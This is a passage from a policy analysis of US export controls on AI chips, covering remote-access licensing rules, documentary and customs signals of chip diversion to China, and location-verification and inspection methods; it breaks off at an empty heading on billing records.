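BIS adds up the access provided across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one customer's chips between connected buildings. Linked data centers are facilities networked, physically or digitally, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each supply 400 H100s to a restricted company count as one supplier of 800.

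Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to several restricted customers. If three unrelated Chinese start-ups rented 300 H100s each, each would have 4.7 million TPP and together they would have 14.2 million, so the operator's need for a licence could depend on whether their computing power is combined. WilmerHale describe BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests a single total.

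Rentals spread across separate providers are harder to detect. Suppose a restricted company rents 400 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. It can use 2,000 chips, or 31.7 million TPP, but each provider supplies only 6.3 million. A provider could identify the customer's Chinese parent and still find nothing that needs a licence, because it has no right to see its competitors' contracts. If the customer dealt through intermediaries, even an official who had all five contracts would have to establish who owned each intermediary before adding up the chips.

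On a literal reading, this arrangement is lawful avoidance unless the sites operate together closely enough to count as linked. Whether they do might depend on software that the customer runs and the providers may know nothing about. Dividing the chips makes it harder to train one very large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. Separate clusters are better suited to work that divides into independent jobs, such as experiments with smaller models or answering users' questions.

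### Indirect access

BIS has also extended the section to intermediaries between the data centre and the restricted company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the requirement can apply if the direct customer is training AI models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or just providing models to one. For example, if a Singaporean firm rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shenzhen, a supplier who knows about the work needs a licence to send the chips, even though the client never logs in.

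The last category could be very wide. A European AI developer might rent 5,000 H100s and have thousands of business customers, one of them Chinese. The operator would have to decide whether all 5,000 chips count towards the threshold or only the small fraction of their work that serves the Chinese customer. It would also have to know that this customer exists, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to amend their contracts to find out.

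### Changes of use and existing contracts

A change of use can itself require a licence, so an operator has to keep track of how much computing power it rents to restricted companies even after it has installed the chips. An operator that rents them 500 H100s supplies 7.9 million TPP. Renting them another 300 would raise the total to 12.7 million, so the operator would need a licence first.

A customer's ownership can also change without any decision by the operator. Suppose a European drug company rents 800 H100s, and a Shanghai group then buys the company. The same staff may continue the same research on the same machines, but the customer now has an ultimate parent in China. The operator may not find out until it next checks who owns its customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that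 ship chips without a licence must warn recipients that a later change of this kind will need one, so the operator will have trouble arguing that it had never heard of the requirement.

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough, so an operator's compliance depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. The applications could also give the agency data on contracts it had never seen. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect that the term includes anything above 12 million TPP.

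The consequence of missing the deadline is also vague. Operators that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions", which presumably means difficulty in buying more chips. WilmerHale add that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would give relief from. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose by not complying than one that plans to expand, at least until it changes how it uses its chips.

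### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is necessary if the data centre provides the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such systems, like the software that sorts items on a shopping site, only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

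A Chinese retailer could therefore use 2,000 H100s in Japan without a licence to rank its products. But with different software, the same chips could train a language model the next day. To comply with most of section 744.24, an operator has to know who its customers are and how many chips they use. To rely on this exemption, it also has to know what they run, but providers generally say they do not look at customers' workloads.

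### The dispute over earlier deployments

BIS says some of these rentals already needed a licence under section 744.23(a)(3), an older control on chips sent abroad "for an entity" that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Holland & Knight quote the agency as saying that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips. In BIS's view, it also covered indirect purchases and the majority use of a data centre mentioned earlier.

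The older control, on this reading, depends on the customer's share of the data centre, while the new one depends on the amount of computing power. A data centre that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company supplies 60 per cent of its capacity but only 9.5 million TPP, so it could fall under the older control alone. One that rents 2,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies supplies just 20 per cent of its capacity but 31.7 million TPP, so only the new control would apply.

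The position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has some merit. "For" is broader than "to", and a data centre built to serve one Chinese tenant is, in ordinary English, for that tenant. The advisory opinions do not strictly contradict this position, because they dealt with renting out computing power, while the 2023 control deals with the earlier shipment of the chips. But the example in BIS's published text of the older control is a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad, which would hold the chips itself. National Law Review also notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly extend the phrase to computing supplied as a service, and mocks BIS for announcing three years later that it always had.

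BIS's argument seems strongest where the seller knew at shipment that a Chinese company would take most of the capacity, and is much weaker where a data centre bought chips for general use and found a Chinese customer afterwards. The agency nevertheless says companies in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure, so operators must decide whether to report conduct that many of their lawyers had considered legal. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) suggests that bare-metal servers rented to Chinese users may be especially hard to defend, since such a server often has only one user.

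Nvidia has reportedly adopted a similar policy. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* relays a CNBC report that the company would not sell to customers that rent more than 50 per cent of their chips to Chinese companies. That policy would permit much more than section 744.24 does. A provider with 10,000 H100s could comply with Nvidia's policy while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, which is more than six times the new threshold.

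### The Remote Access Security Act

The new control could be challenged in court. WilmerHale doubt whether Congress has given BIS the authority for all of it, particularly if the agency is in effect licensing a service that foreign companies provide. They note that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. BIS can answer that the licence requirement formally applies to exports and transfers of chips, and that the EAR have long treated a change of use as a transfer. That answer is less convincing for an existing data centre that keeps serving the same customers.

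The bill would remove most doubt about BIS's authority by extending export controls to remote access by foreign persons. It would also apply to data centres in the United States, which section 744.24 does not cover because chips installed there have not left the country. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but says information about this is much more limited. The bill would not itself impose a ban, because BIS would still have to write regulations using the new power.

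The House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), and senators from both parties have sponsored a companion bill. The Senate had not passed the revised version by mid-November. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

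### Does renting give restricted companies what the controls deny them?

Supporters of restrictions on remote access argue that it makes no sense to stop a company from buying a chip while letting it rent the same chip. Tan largely agrees that renting can substitute for owning. He considers cloud computing more than sufficient for training frontier models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial needs, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Cloud computing is less suitable for autonomous weapons and battlefield decision-support systems, because a distant server may be too slow or unreachable. But a military could still train models for these uses on rented chips and run them on its own hardware.

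The main objection to this premise, relayed by Tan, is that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be true of the very largest models, but renting on the scale of these deals is still a substantial substitute for buying. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 2,300 B200s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than the European threshold mentioned above, and Tencent's contract was for over six times as many chips.

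### Does it keep them visible and revocable?

Opponents of restrictions reply that when Chinese companies rent chips, American agencies might learn what the companies are doing, and the companies' access can be cut off. The United States would lose these advantages if the companies used smuggled or domestic chips instead.

The argument that rented chips can be monitored depends on whether anyone does so. According to Tan, cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical ability. A provider also has less access to a bare-metal server than to one that runs the provider's management software. The US government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, but Tencent's provider is Japanese. Tan suspects that Chinese companies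 prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can collect less there. The argument is therefore strongest for data centres in the United States, where there is the least evidence of Chinese rental. It also applies to some extent to data centres that American companies operate in South-East Asia. How much intelligence any of this yields is secret.

Export enforcement officials may not learn what a provider notices, either. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a proposal by two members of Congress to let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors say that companies need legal clarity before they will report. If they are right, some American providers have suspected misuse and not reported it.

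The claim that access is revocable is sounder, because a provider can close an account in minutes, while the US government cannot recall a chip that is already in China. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained, and the government cannot close the account itself. Before November 2026, the government had no clear power to make a foreign provider close an account, and it would first have had to find out about the contract.

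Tan also gives a strategic reason to wait. The threat to cut off rented chips gives Washington leverage over Beijing, and carrying it out would use up that leverage and encourage China to make more of its own chips. China might also retaliate, as it did after the Affiliates Rule by limiting rare-earth exports. But this argument weakens over time, because Beijing is already pushing its technology companies to use domestic chips, and the threat to withdraw American ones will matter less as that push succeeds.

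Case-by-case licensing could preserve some of what both sides want. BIS could allow a rental on condition that the operator reports who uses the chips and how heavily, just as it requires buyers of H200s in China to screen their remote users. The agency would then have new information about large contracts and a licence it could revoke. It would learn nothing this way about a customer renting 700 H100s from one provider, or 2,000 chips spread among five.

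## Company, trade and purchase records as early signals

A restricted company that wants chips usually leaves some paperwork before it gets them. Someone incorporates a buyer, borrows money, answers a seller's questions, leases space in a data centre and fills in shipping forms. Enforcers can read some of these records before the deal is completed and others only long afterwards. The lead times in the table below are rough estimates based on how each record is created.

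| Record | Route it can reveal | When it appears | Who holds it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New company, or a change of directors or shareholders | Front company or takeover | Before a front company's first order, but often after a takeover closes | Company registers, stock exchanges | A new project, an ordinary sale |
| Loan or pledge of shares | Control without ownership | Often before the borrower orders chips | Lender and borrower, some public registers | Normal borrowing |
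| KYC file | Front company, restricted owner, rental through an intermediary | Before the sale or rental | Seller or cloud provider | Complicated ownership for tax or family reasons |
| Business that does not fit the order | Front company | Before the sale | Seller, company registers | A firm entering a new trade |
| Order too large for the buyer's power supply | Hidden resale | Before shipment | Seller, landlord, electricity company | A second site, a late building |
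| Export documents | Diversion in transit | Days or weeks before delivery | Exporter, freight company, customs, BIS | A clerical error, a new warehouse |
| Customs data | Diversion through third countries | At the border for officials, months later for outsiders | Customs authorities, trade-data firms | Testing, repairs, growing demand |
| Public purchase notice | Resale or rental inside China | Usually after the chips have entered China | The buyer, government databases | Old stock, licensed chips |

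### Company filings and loans

Company registers can give earlier warning of a front company than of a takeover. A front company has to be incorporated before it places its first order, so a seller can find out that a customer asking for $50 million of servers is three months old. After a share sale, the register normally changes only once the buyer has control. Enforcers get more notice if one of the parties is listed on a stock exchange, because listed companies usually have to announce large deals when they sign them.

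Neither pattern is suspicious in itself. Developers often create a separate company for each data centre to keep its debts separate from those of their other projects, and founders sell businesses for many reasons.

An omission from a filing can also be a signal. Asia Times reports that the Chinese server maker Inspur stopped mentioning Aivres Systems, an affiliate with operations in the United States, in the annual report it published in April 2024. Eleven months later, BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List, but not Aivres. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur held 33 per cent of Aivres. Anyone comparing Inspur's annual reports could have spotted the omission long before the Journal's report. But companies also drop a business from their reports after selling most of it, and a remaining stake of 33 per cent is consistent with a genuine sale.

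A lender can gain influence without owning any shares, as Lotus did with its loan to Douro in the earlier example. When an owner pledges shares as security for a loan, the lender may take them if the borrower defaults. England and Singapore, among others, keep public registers of many kinds of security that companies give, and an entry may appear before the borrower has ordered any chips. But the entry may name only an agent acting for the real lender. Most data centres borrow heavily, so a loan means little unless an investigator can identify who is behind it.

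Public evidence of hidden loans to chip buyers is thin. Benzinga's *Tip of the iceberg Culper Research targets Nvidia's alleged China problem* relays Culper Research's allegation that Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Culper is a short seller and stands to profit if Nvidia's share price falls.

### What sellers learn from their customers

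Sellers of AI chips already ask most customers for a name, an address, a date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS also require customers in high-risk cases to disclose their ultimate owners and the owners' percentage stakes, their directors, the intended use and the address where the chips will run. The seller would check the names against US government lists, probably with commercial software that maps ownership from public filings. Such software can connect a customer to a company on these lists through several holding companies, but not if the relevant country keeps shareholdings secret or the data are out of date.

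These checks also depend on the customer's honesty. The Wire China reports that a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips) from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. Hao Global's representative told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for a user in the United States, although the real buyer was in Shenzhen. Because a domestic sale needs no export licence, the lie removed the main reason to investigate further. Lenovo might have exposed it by contacting the supposed American user directly.

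Even an accurate KYC file goes out of date. Avellar and Grunewald point out that KYC screens a buyer before export but cannot monitor the buyer afterwards. If the Hangzhou company Willow bought Douro's parent after Douro had passed every check, the seller might not find out until Douro placed another order. A cloud provider is better placed, because it deals with its customer throughout the rental and can repeat the check. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that refusing a customer may only send it to other providers.

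Governments seldom see these files. Shortly after the November 2026 rule took effect, Malaysia's trade ministry still had no details of data centres' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that operators had never had to disclose this information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

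The November rule will give BIS some of this information. Suppliers must keep records of what they learn about a data centre's customer checks, according to The National Law Review, but BIS will have to ask for them. BIS will automatically receive monthly reports only on exempt shipments to US-headquartered companies in the five countries the rule singles out. These reports identify each party's ultimate parent and the model and number of chips, but the recipients are probably among the buyers least likely to be fronts for Chinese companies. The rule also abolished a special authorisation for approved data centres that required its holders to keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year.

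An outside audit could at least establish whether sellers carry out the checks they are supposed to. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS compare sellers' KYC reports with export licences and shipment records to find large shipments that have no report. This would catch missing reports much more easily than false ones.

Sellers can also check whether an order fits the customer's business. In a Florida case described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors alleged that two men created a fake property company in Tampa as a front, and that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. AI chips are an odd purchase for a property company, and a seller could have noticed this before shipping. Such an order would be a weaker warning sign in Malaysia, where The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) names several property developers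 among the main beneficiaries of the data-centre boom. Avellar and Grunewald add that a sophisticated buyer could set up or acquire a front company whose stated business would justify the order.

A seller that skips such questions takes a legal risk. BIS published red flags and recommended checks for AI chips in May 2025. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warns that BIS could treat a company's failure to update its policies as an aggravating factor in a later case.

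### Checking an order against the power supply

A company that intends to run its servers needs electricity for them, and electrical capacity is much harder to fake than a business description. Suppose Meridian, a hypothetical company in Malaysia, orders 500 servers with eight H100s each. It shows the seller a lease for 2 megawatts (MW) of power, including cooling, at a local data centre. Assume, as round planning figures, that each server draws 10 kilowatts (kW) at full load and that cooling and other equipment add 30 per cent.

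Power needed = 500 servers × 10 kW × 1.3 = 6,500 kW = 6.5 MW

Servers the lease can support = 2,000 kW ÷ 13 kW = 153

The other 347 servers, with 2,776 chips, cannot run at full load at the address Meridian gave.

The seller should test this result with assumptions more favourable to the buyer. If each server drew only 7 kW and cooling added 20 per cent, the order would need 4.2 MW, still more than twice the capacity in Meridian's lease. A 2 MW supply would leave only 4 kW for each of the 500 servers, including cooling, but the eight H100s in each server have a combined power rating of 5.6 kW, so the mismatch is clear. If the lease were for 5 MW, however, the result would depend on the seller's assumptions, and a shortfall would prove little.

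Meridian may still have a good explanation. It may have a second site, be waiting for its landlord to finish a building, or have ordered early because it expects a shortage. It should be able to support any of these with a document that the seller can confirm with the landlord or the electricity company. If it cannot, the seller has an unresolved red flag and should not ship.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a buyer with 6.5 MW can still resell the servers. Each seller also knows only about its own orders. If Meridian bought 150 servers from each of three suppliers, each order would need 1.95 MW and fit within the lease, but together they would need 5.85 MW.

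Some evidence suggests the check could work in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes the indictment in the Super Micro case, which alleges that the Thai buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was ordering. But prosecutors also charged people at the seller, and a check run by a company's own staff is little use if those staff are part of the scheme.

Malaysia may make it more expensive to hold unused power capacity just for appearances. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that an operator that books 100 MW and uses 50 will have to pay for all 100. The comparison still has to be made buyer by buyer, because almost any national import total would look reasonable beside Malaysia's total capacity. The Business Times puts the projects with secured electricity supply there at 12.3 gigawatts,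 which could run about 7.6 million H100s on the assumptions above.

### Export documents and customs data

Exporters in the United States must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave. BIS and the customs service can see these filings, but the public cannot. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips from the invoice, through the airline's or shipping company's documents, to the warehouse that receives them. If the quantity or address changes along the way, an official may be able to ask why while the goods are still in transit.

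False documents can defeat checks of trade and purchase records. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network*, prosecutors allege that intermediaries obtained Nvidia chips by pretending that they were for customers in the United States or permitted third countries. According to California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*, workers replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, and the shipping papers described the chips as adapters and other ordinary parts, so an official searching the filings for Nvidia processors would not have found them. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that enforcers could follow every chip through foreign resellers, because that would require access to the resellers' records. They see documentation checks mainly as a way to confirm that US companies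 are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

Customs data can also reveal shipments between foreign countries. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an open-source investigation by All Eyes on Wagner, used trade data to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, together worth $642,060, destined for two Chinese companies. In one case, a Vietnamese firm linked to a Chinese company's website sent 24 A100s to a Hong Kong company, Elb International, in July and October 2024. The investigation was published in May 2025, seven months after the last of these shipments. A Vietnamese customs officer could have seen the declaration at the time, but would have needed a reason to look into the recipient.

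National trade totals can also suggest a possible smuggling route. In the first quarter of 2025, Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Smuggling could produce such a rise, but so could purchases by Chinese-owned subsidiaries or a boom in data centres. Buyers also had a lawful reason to hurry, because the Diffusion Rule was then due to restrict shipments to Malaysia from May.

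Malaysian officials seem to have had trouble using their own records. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers and told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Import declarations normally name an importer, so officials presumably struggle to tell which declarations cover controlled chips and who the final customers are. In mid-November Johari had said that some tenants of data centres imported chips and later re-exported them. He then said he had seen no documents proving it, and that investigators would check shipping manifests and customs declarations (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). The government now plans to make data centres disclose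 how many controlled chips they import, but does not expect to introduce the bill until 2027.

### What C4ADS found in the records

A September 2026 study by C4ADS (2026) is the most useful public test of how much these records reveal. C4ADS is an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade and gets most of its money from the US government. The study combined Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records to describe three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

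The first is direct purchase by Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), an earlier summary of this work, reports that buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products and bought them from regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. One state institute bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University had published a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract.

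The university's tender preceded its purchase, which is unusual for this kind of evidence. But a reseller might already have had the chips in a warehouse in China, and might even have bought them lawfully, so the tender was not necessarily an early warning of smuggling. When Reuters found restricted chips in Chinese tenders in 2024, Nvidia said the products had been widely available before the restrictions, and the reporters could not determine whether the sellers were using old stock (The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*).

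Purchases of newer chips are hard to explain as stock left over from before the controls. The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* carries a Reuters review of 26 Chinese records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s in October for about $123,000. Nvidia launched the H200 after the controls began, so the chips must have entered China either illegally or under a licence for another buyer. The university had also signed two seven-month contracts in January to rent servers with eight H200s each. Someone who found the rental records immediately would have had months to act. However, the records gave little information about where the servers were, and the providers were Chinese companies over which Washington has little power.

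The second pathway runs through other Asian countries. C4ADS traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Drawing on the full study, Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that two Hong Kong companies dominated the imports. One was ELB International, which All Eyes on Wagner had already identified as a recipient. The other, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025. If the $13.4 million includes that day's trade, then that day accounts for about 65 per cent of the total, and the result depends heavily on a few entries. Some expensive shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and some had suspiciously round values. But chips also travel to Vietnam for testing, so some of these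 shipments have a plausible commercial purpose.

The third pathway is opaque ownership. C4ADS's example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. C4ADS's summary gives the $4.6 billion only as the value of Megaspeed's imports, so it does not belong in a total of traced diversions. The Tom's Hardware article, however, describes the whole amount as chips that went to China.

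Excluding Megaspeed, C4ADS traced about $15.1 million. Its summary does not give the number of chips in the 50 shipments, but at an assumed $30,000 per chip it would be about 450. Adding the 56 chips from universities brings the total to roughly 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that smugglers moved 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000.

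500 ÷ 466,000 ≈ 0.11 per cent

Many of the chips may have been older and cheaper. At $15,000 each, the total would be about 950 chips, which is 0.2 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate and 0.45 per cent of its lower bound. The periods also do not match exactly, but no reasonable adjustment would make the traced share large.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly and searched only about six months of government records. Searching more records would help only to a limited extent. In an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and found chips worth $6.48 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Public databases also contain only a fraction of purchases by Chinese state bodies (Taipei Times, 2024), and private companies do not normally publish theirs.

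The 0.11 per cent figure measures how often an outsider can follow named chips all the way to China. It is not the authorities' detection rate, because they have export filings, informants and legal powers that C4ADS lacks. Customs data were much better for identifying who had imported chips into South-East Asia. Thairath reports that Malaysian and Indonesian customs data recorded about 136,000 Nvidia chips imported by Megaspeed. Trade data may therefore be more useful for choosing which importers to inspect than for proving where their chips went.

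### How strong are these checks?

Avellar and Grunewald rate four record-based checks for effectiveness.

| Check | In use already? | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Export documentation | Similar checks exist | Low |
| Enhanced KYC | Yes | Medium |
| Independent audits of KYC | Similar checks exist | Medium |
| Declared use against line of business | Similar checks exist | Low |

The researchers considered three kinds of opponent: well-resourced organisations linked to a state, commercial buyers using shell companies, and firms set up to broker forbidden sales. "Low" means that a check can flag problems but a moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone. "Medium" means that it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated opponent could get around it. The researchers based the ratings on judgement, not tests. The ratings do not correspond to percentages, so multiplying them together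 would not give the chance of catching a front company.

The ratings seem reasonable given the known cases, in which buyers allegedly lied to sellers or disguised goods on shipping papers. Avellar and Grunewald argue that each check makes evasion somewhat harder, and that this effect compounds when enforcers combine several checks. How much it compounds depends on where the information comes from. A buyer who invents an American customer, as Hao Global did, can use the same lie in the KYC questionnaire, the declaration of use and the sale paperwork, so three checks may add little to one. A seller would gain more from asking the landlord or electricity company about the buyer's power supply, because the buyer would then need help from someone outside the sale to give a false answer.

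## Signals from installed chips, data centres and customers' use

A chip that stays in its rack gives the same location reading after its owner or user changes. Suppose Willow, the Hangzhou company in the earlier example, buys Douro's parent, and Douro then rents all 2,000 of its H100s to a company in Shenzhen. A perfect tracking device on each chip would still show it in Portugal. Tracking can expose smuggling, but enforcers need other evidence to discover a takeover or a rental.

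Most proposals for checking on chips after delivery concern their location. Of the ten mechanisms that Avellar and Grunewald examine, six verify where the chips are, two who the buyer is, and two what the buyer does with the chips.

### Location checks by signal delay

Recent AI chips each contain a unique cryptographic key, which lets a chip prove its identity. In a delay-based location check, a trusted computer at a known place (a "landmark server") sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with its key. The server measures how long the exchange took and uses the delay to calculate the maximum distance between them.

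Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 1 ms therefore limits the distance to 200 × 1 ÷ 2 = 100 km. (Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per ms, so the maximum with any technology is 150 km.) The chip also uses part of the measured time to prepare its reply, so it must be somewhat closer than the formula allows.

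A short delay proves that a chip is near the server, but a long delay can have causes other than distance, because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route or waits at a busy switch. The server can therefore repeat the measurement and keep the shortest result. If that is still too long, the check has not confirmed the chip's location, and someone has to find out why.

How short the delay must be to rule out China depends on the server's distance from the country. Lisbon is nearly 7,000 km from the closest point in China, so a reply to a server there within 20 ms, which puts the chip no more than 2,000 km away, easily rules it out. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, and a 10 ms reply would still rule out China. But Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a 2 ms reply, which allows a distance of 200 km, would not rule it out. *Location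 Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export enforcement. That seems right for most countries, provided there are enough landmark servers near borders like Vietnam's with China.

The cost estimates differ, but all are low. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same research, estimate under $1 million for the chips' software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 420 chips at $30,000 each.

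A capable adversary can falsify delays, though IAPS considers this harder than falsifying a GPS position.

A more basic weakness is that a chip cannot answer a landmark server until someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so a chip diverted before then may never answer one. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the checks would miss diversion between export and installation, which is when much of the known smuggling happens. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald explains that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them to China.

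A chip's failure to reply could signal diversion if officials had a registry of which chips should be replying, but the signal might come too late. Suppose buyers had to connect their chips within 60 days of delivery, and a dishonest buyer sent its chips on to China in 20. Officials would notice the missing replies 40 days after the diversion was complete.

The prospects are better for chips that already reply every day. If 500 of Douro's 2,000 chips stopped replying overnight, an official could know the next morning, perhaps weeks before anyone could deliver them to a buyer in China. Ordinary breakdowns would not cause such a drop. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips a year, equivalent to about nine of Douro's. However, a network fault could stop 500 chips replying at once,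 so the official would have to contact Douro before concluding that the chips had been removed.

None of this would help detect Willow's takeover, because the key identifies the chip and the purchase does not change the key. A registry could also list each chip's owner, but it would show the takeover only if someone reported it.

### Inspections

Inspectors can count chips that are switched off or still in their boxes. They choose a random sample of chips at the data centre and compare the serial numbers with those on record. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits "high" for effectiveness, meaning that even a well-resourced opponent would find them hard to evade. The rating applies to verifying the chips' location, not to detecting a hidden owner.

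Inspections depend on good records. Licence applications and export filings show BIS how many chips a company has received over the years, but that may differ from how many should be in the building today, and the EAR's general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. An inspector can still recognise a gross mismatch, such as a building too small to hold the several thousand chips BIS expects to find there. In that case a violation has probably occurred, even if nobody knows the chips' serial numbers.

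Stickers with the right serial numbers prove little. In the Super Micro case, for example, prosecutors allege that inspections were staged. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work and verify the credentials of the people showing them round. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and use its key to verify its identity.

On-site inspections are also expensive, and each one shows only where the chips were that day. Ansari considers them ready to use now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a bill before Congress provides for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the practical point is sound, since an operator that knows the date can prepare.

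Video inspection is a cheaper option, in which an auditor watches fixed cameras in the server room or directs an employee who walks through the building with a camera. Because software can now generate convincing live video, Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the employee unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just supplied. For fixed cameras, they suggest placing each one in view of another, so that any tampering is recorded. They rate both forms of video inspection "medium".

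An inspector with the right powers could also learn about ownership and use. At Douro, the inspector would ask for the share register, the loan agreements and the list of customers. Avellar and Grunewald would have companies provide mostly narrower documents before a visit: the export licence, a statement of end use, an inventory, a floor plan, and shipping and receiving logs. BIS could require the ownership, loan and customer records as a condition of a licence. Without them, inspectors who visited Douro a week after the takeover would find the same staff and the right number of chips, and would probably report that everything was in order.

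### Requests to return a chip

BIS could inspect a few chips without site visits by having their owners send them in. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which the agency picks serial numbers at random and gives each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chip and send it back. If a chip was late or missing, the agency would investigate.

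The burden on honest owners looks small, because data centres already remove faulty chips and BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock. The government's burden is larger, because it would need a registry of chips and owners, secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

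They rate this method "high" too, though nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls. Meeting the 48-hour deadline would not by itself prove where the parcel started, since a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes much less time than that. They therefore propose that owners use an established courier, whose records would help show the parcel's origin.

A request to return a chip might reveal that a company has sold its servers, but not that the company itself has been bought. If Douro had sold its servers to another company, it could return a chip only with the new holder's help. If Willow had bought Douro, Douro's staff would still take the chip out of the same rack and meet the deadline.

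### Billing and usage records

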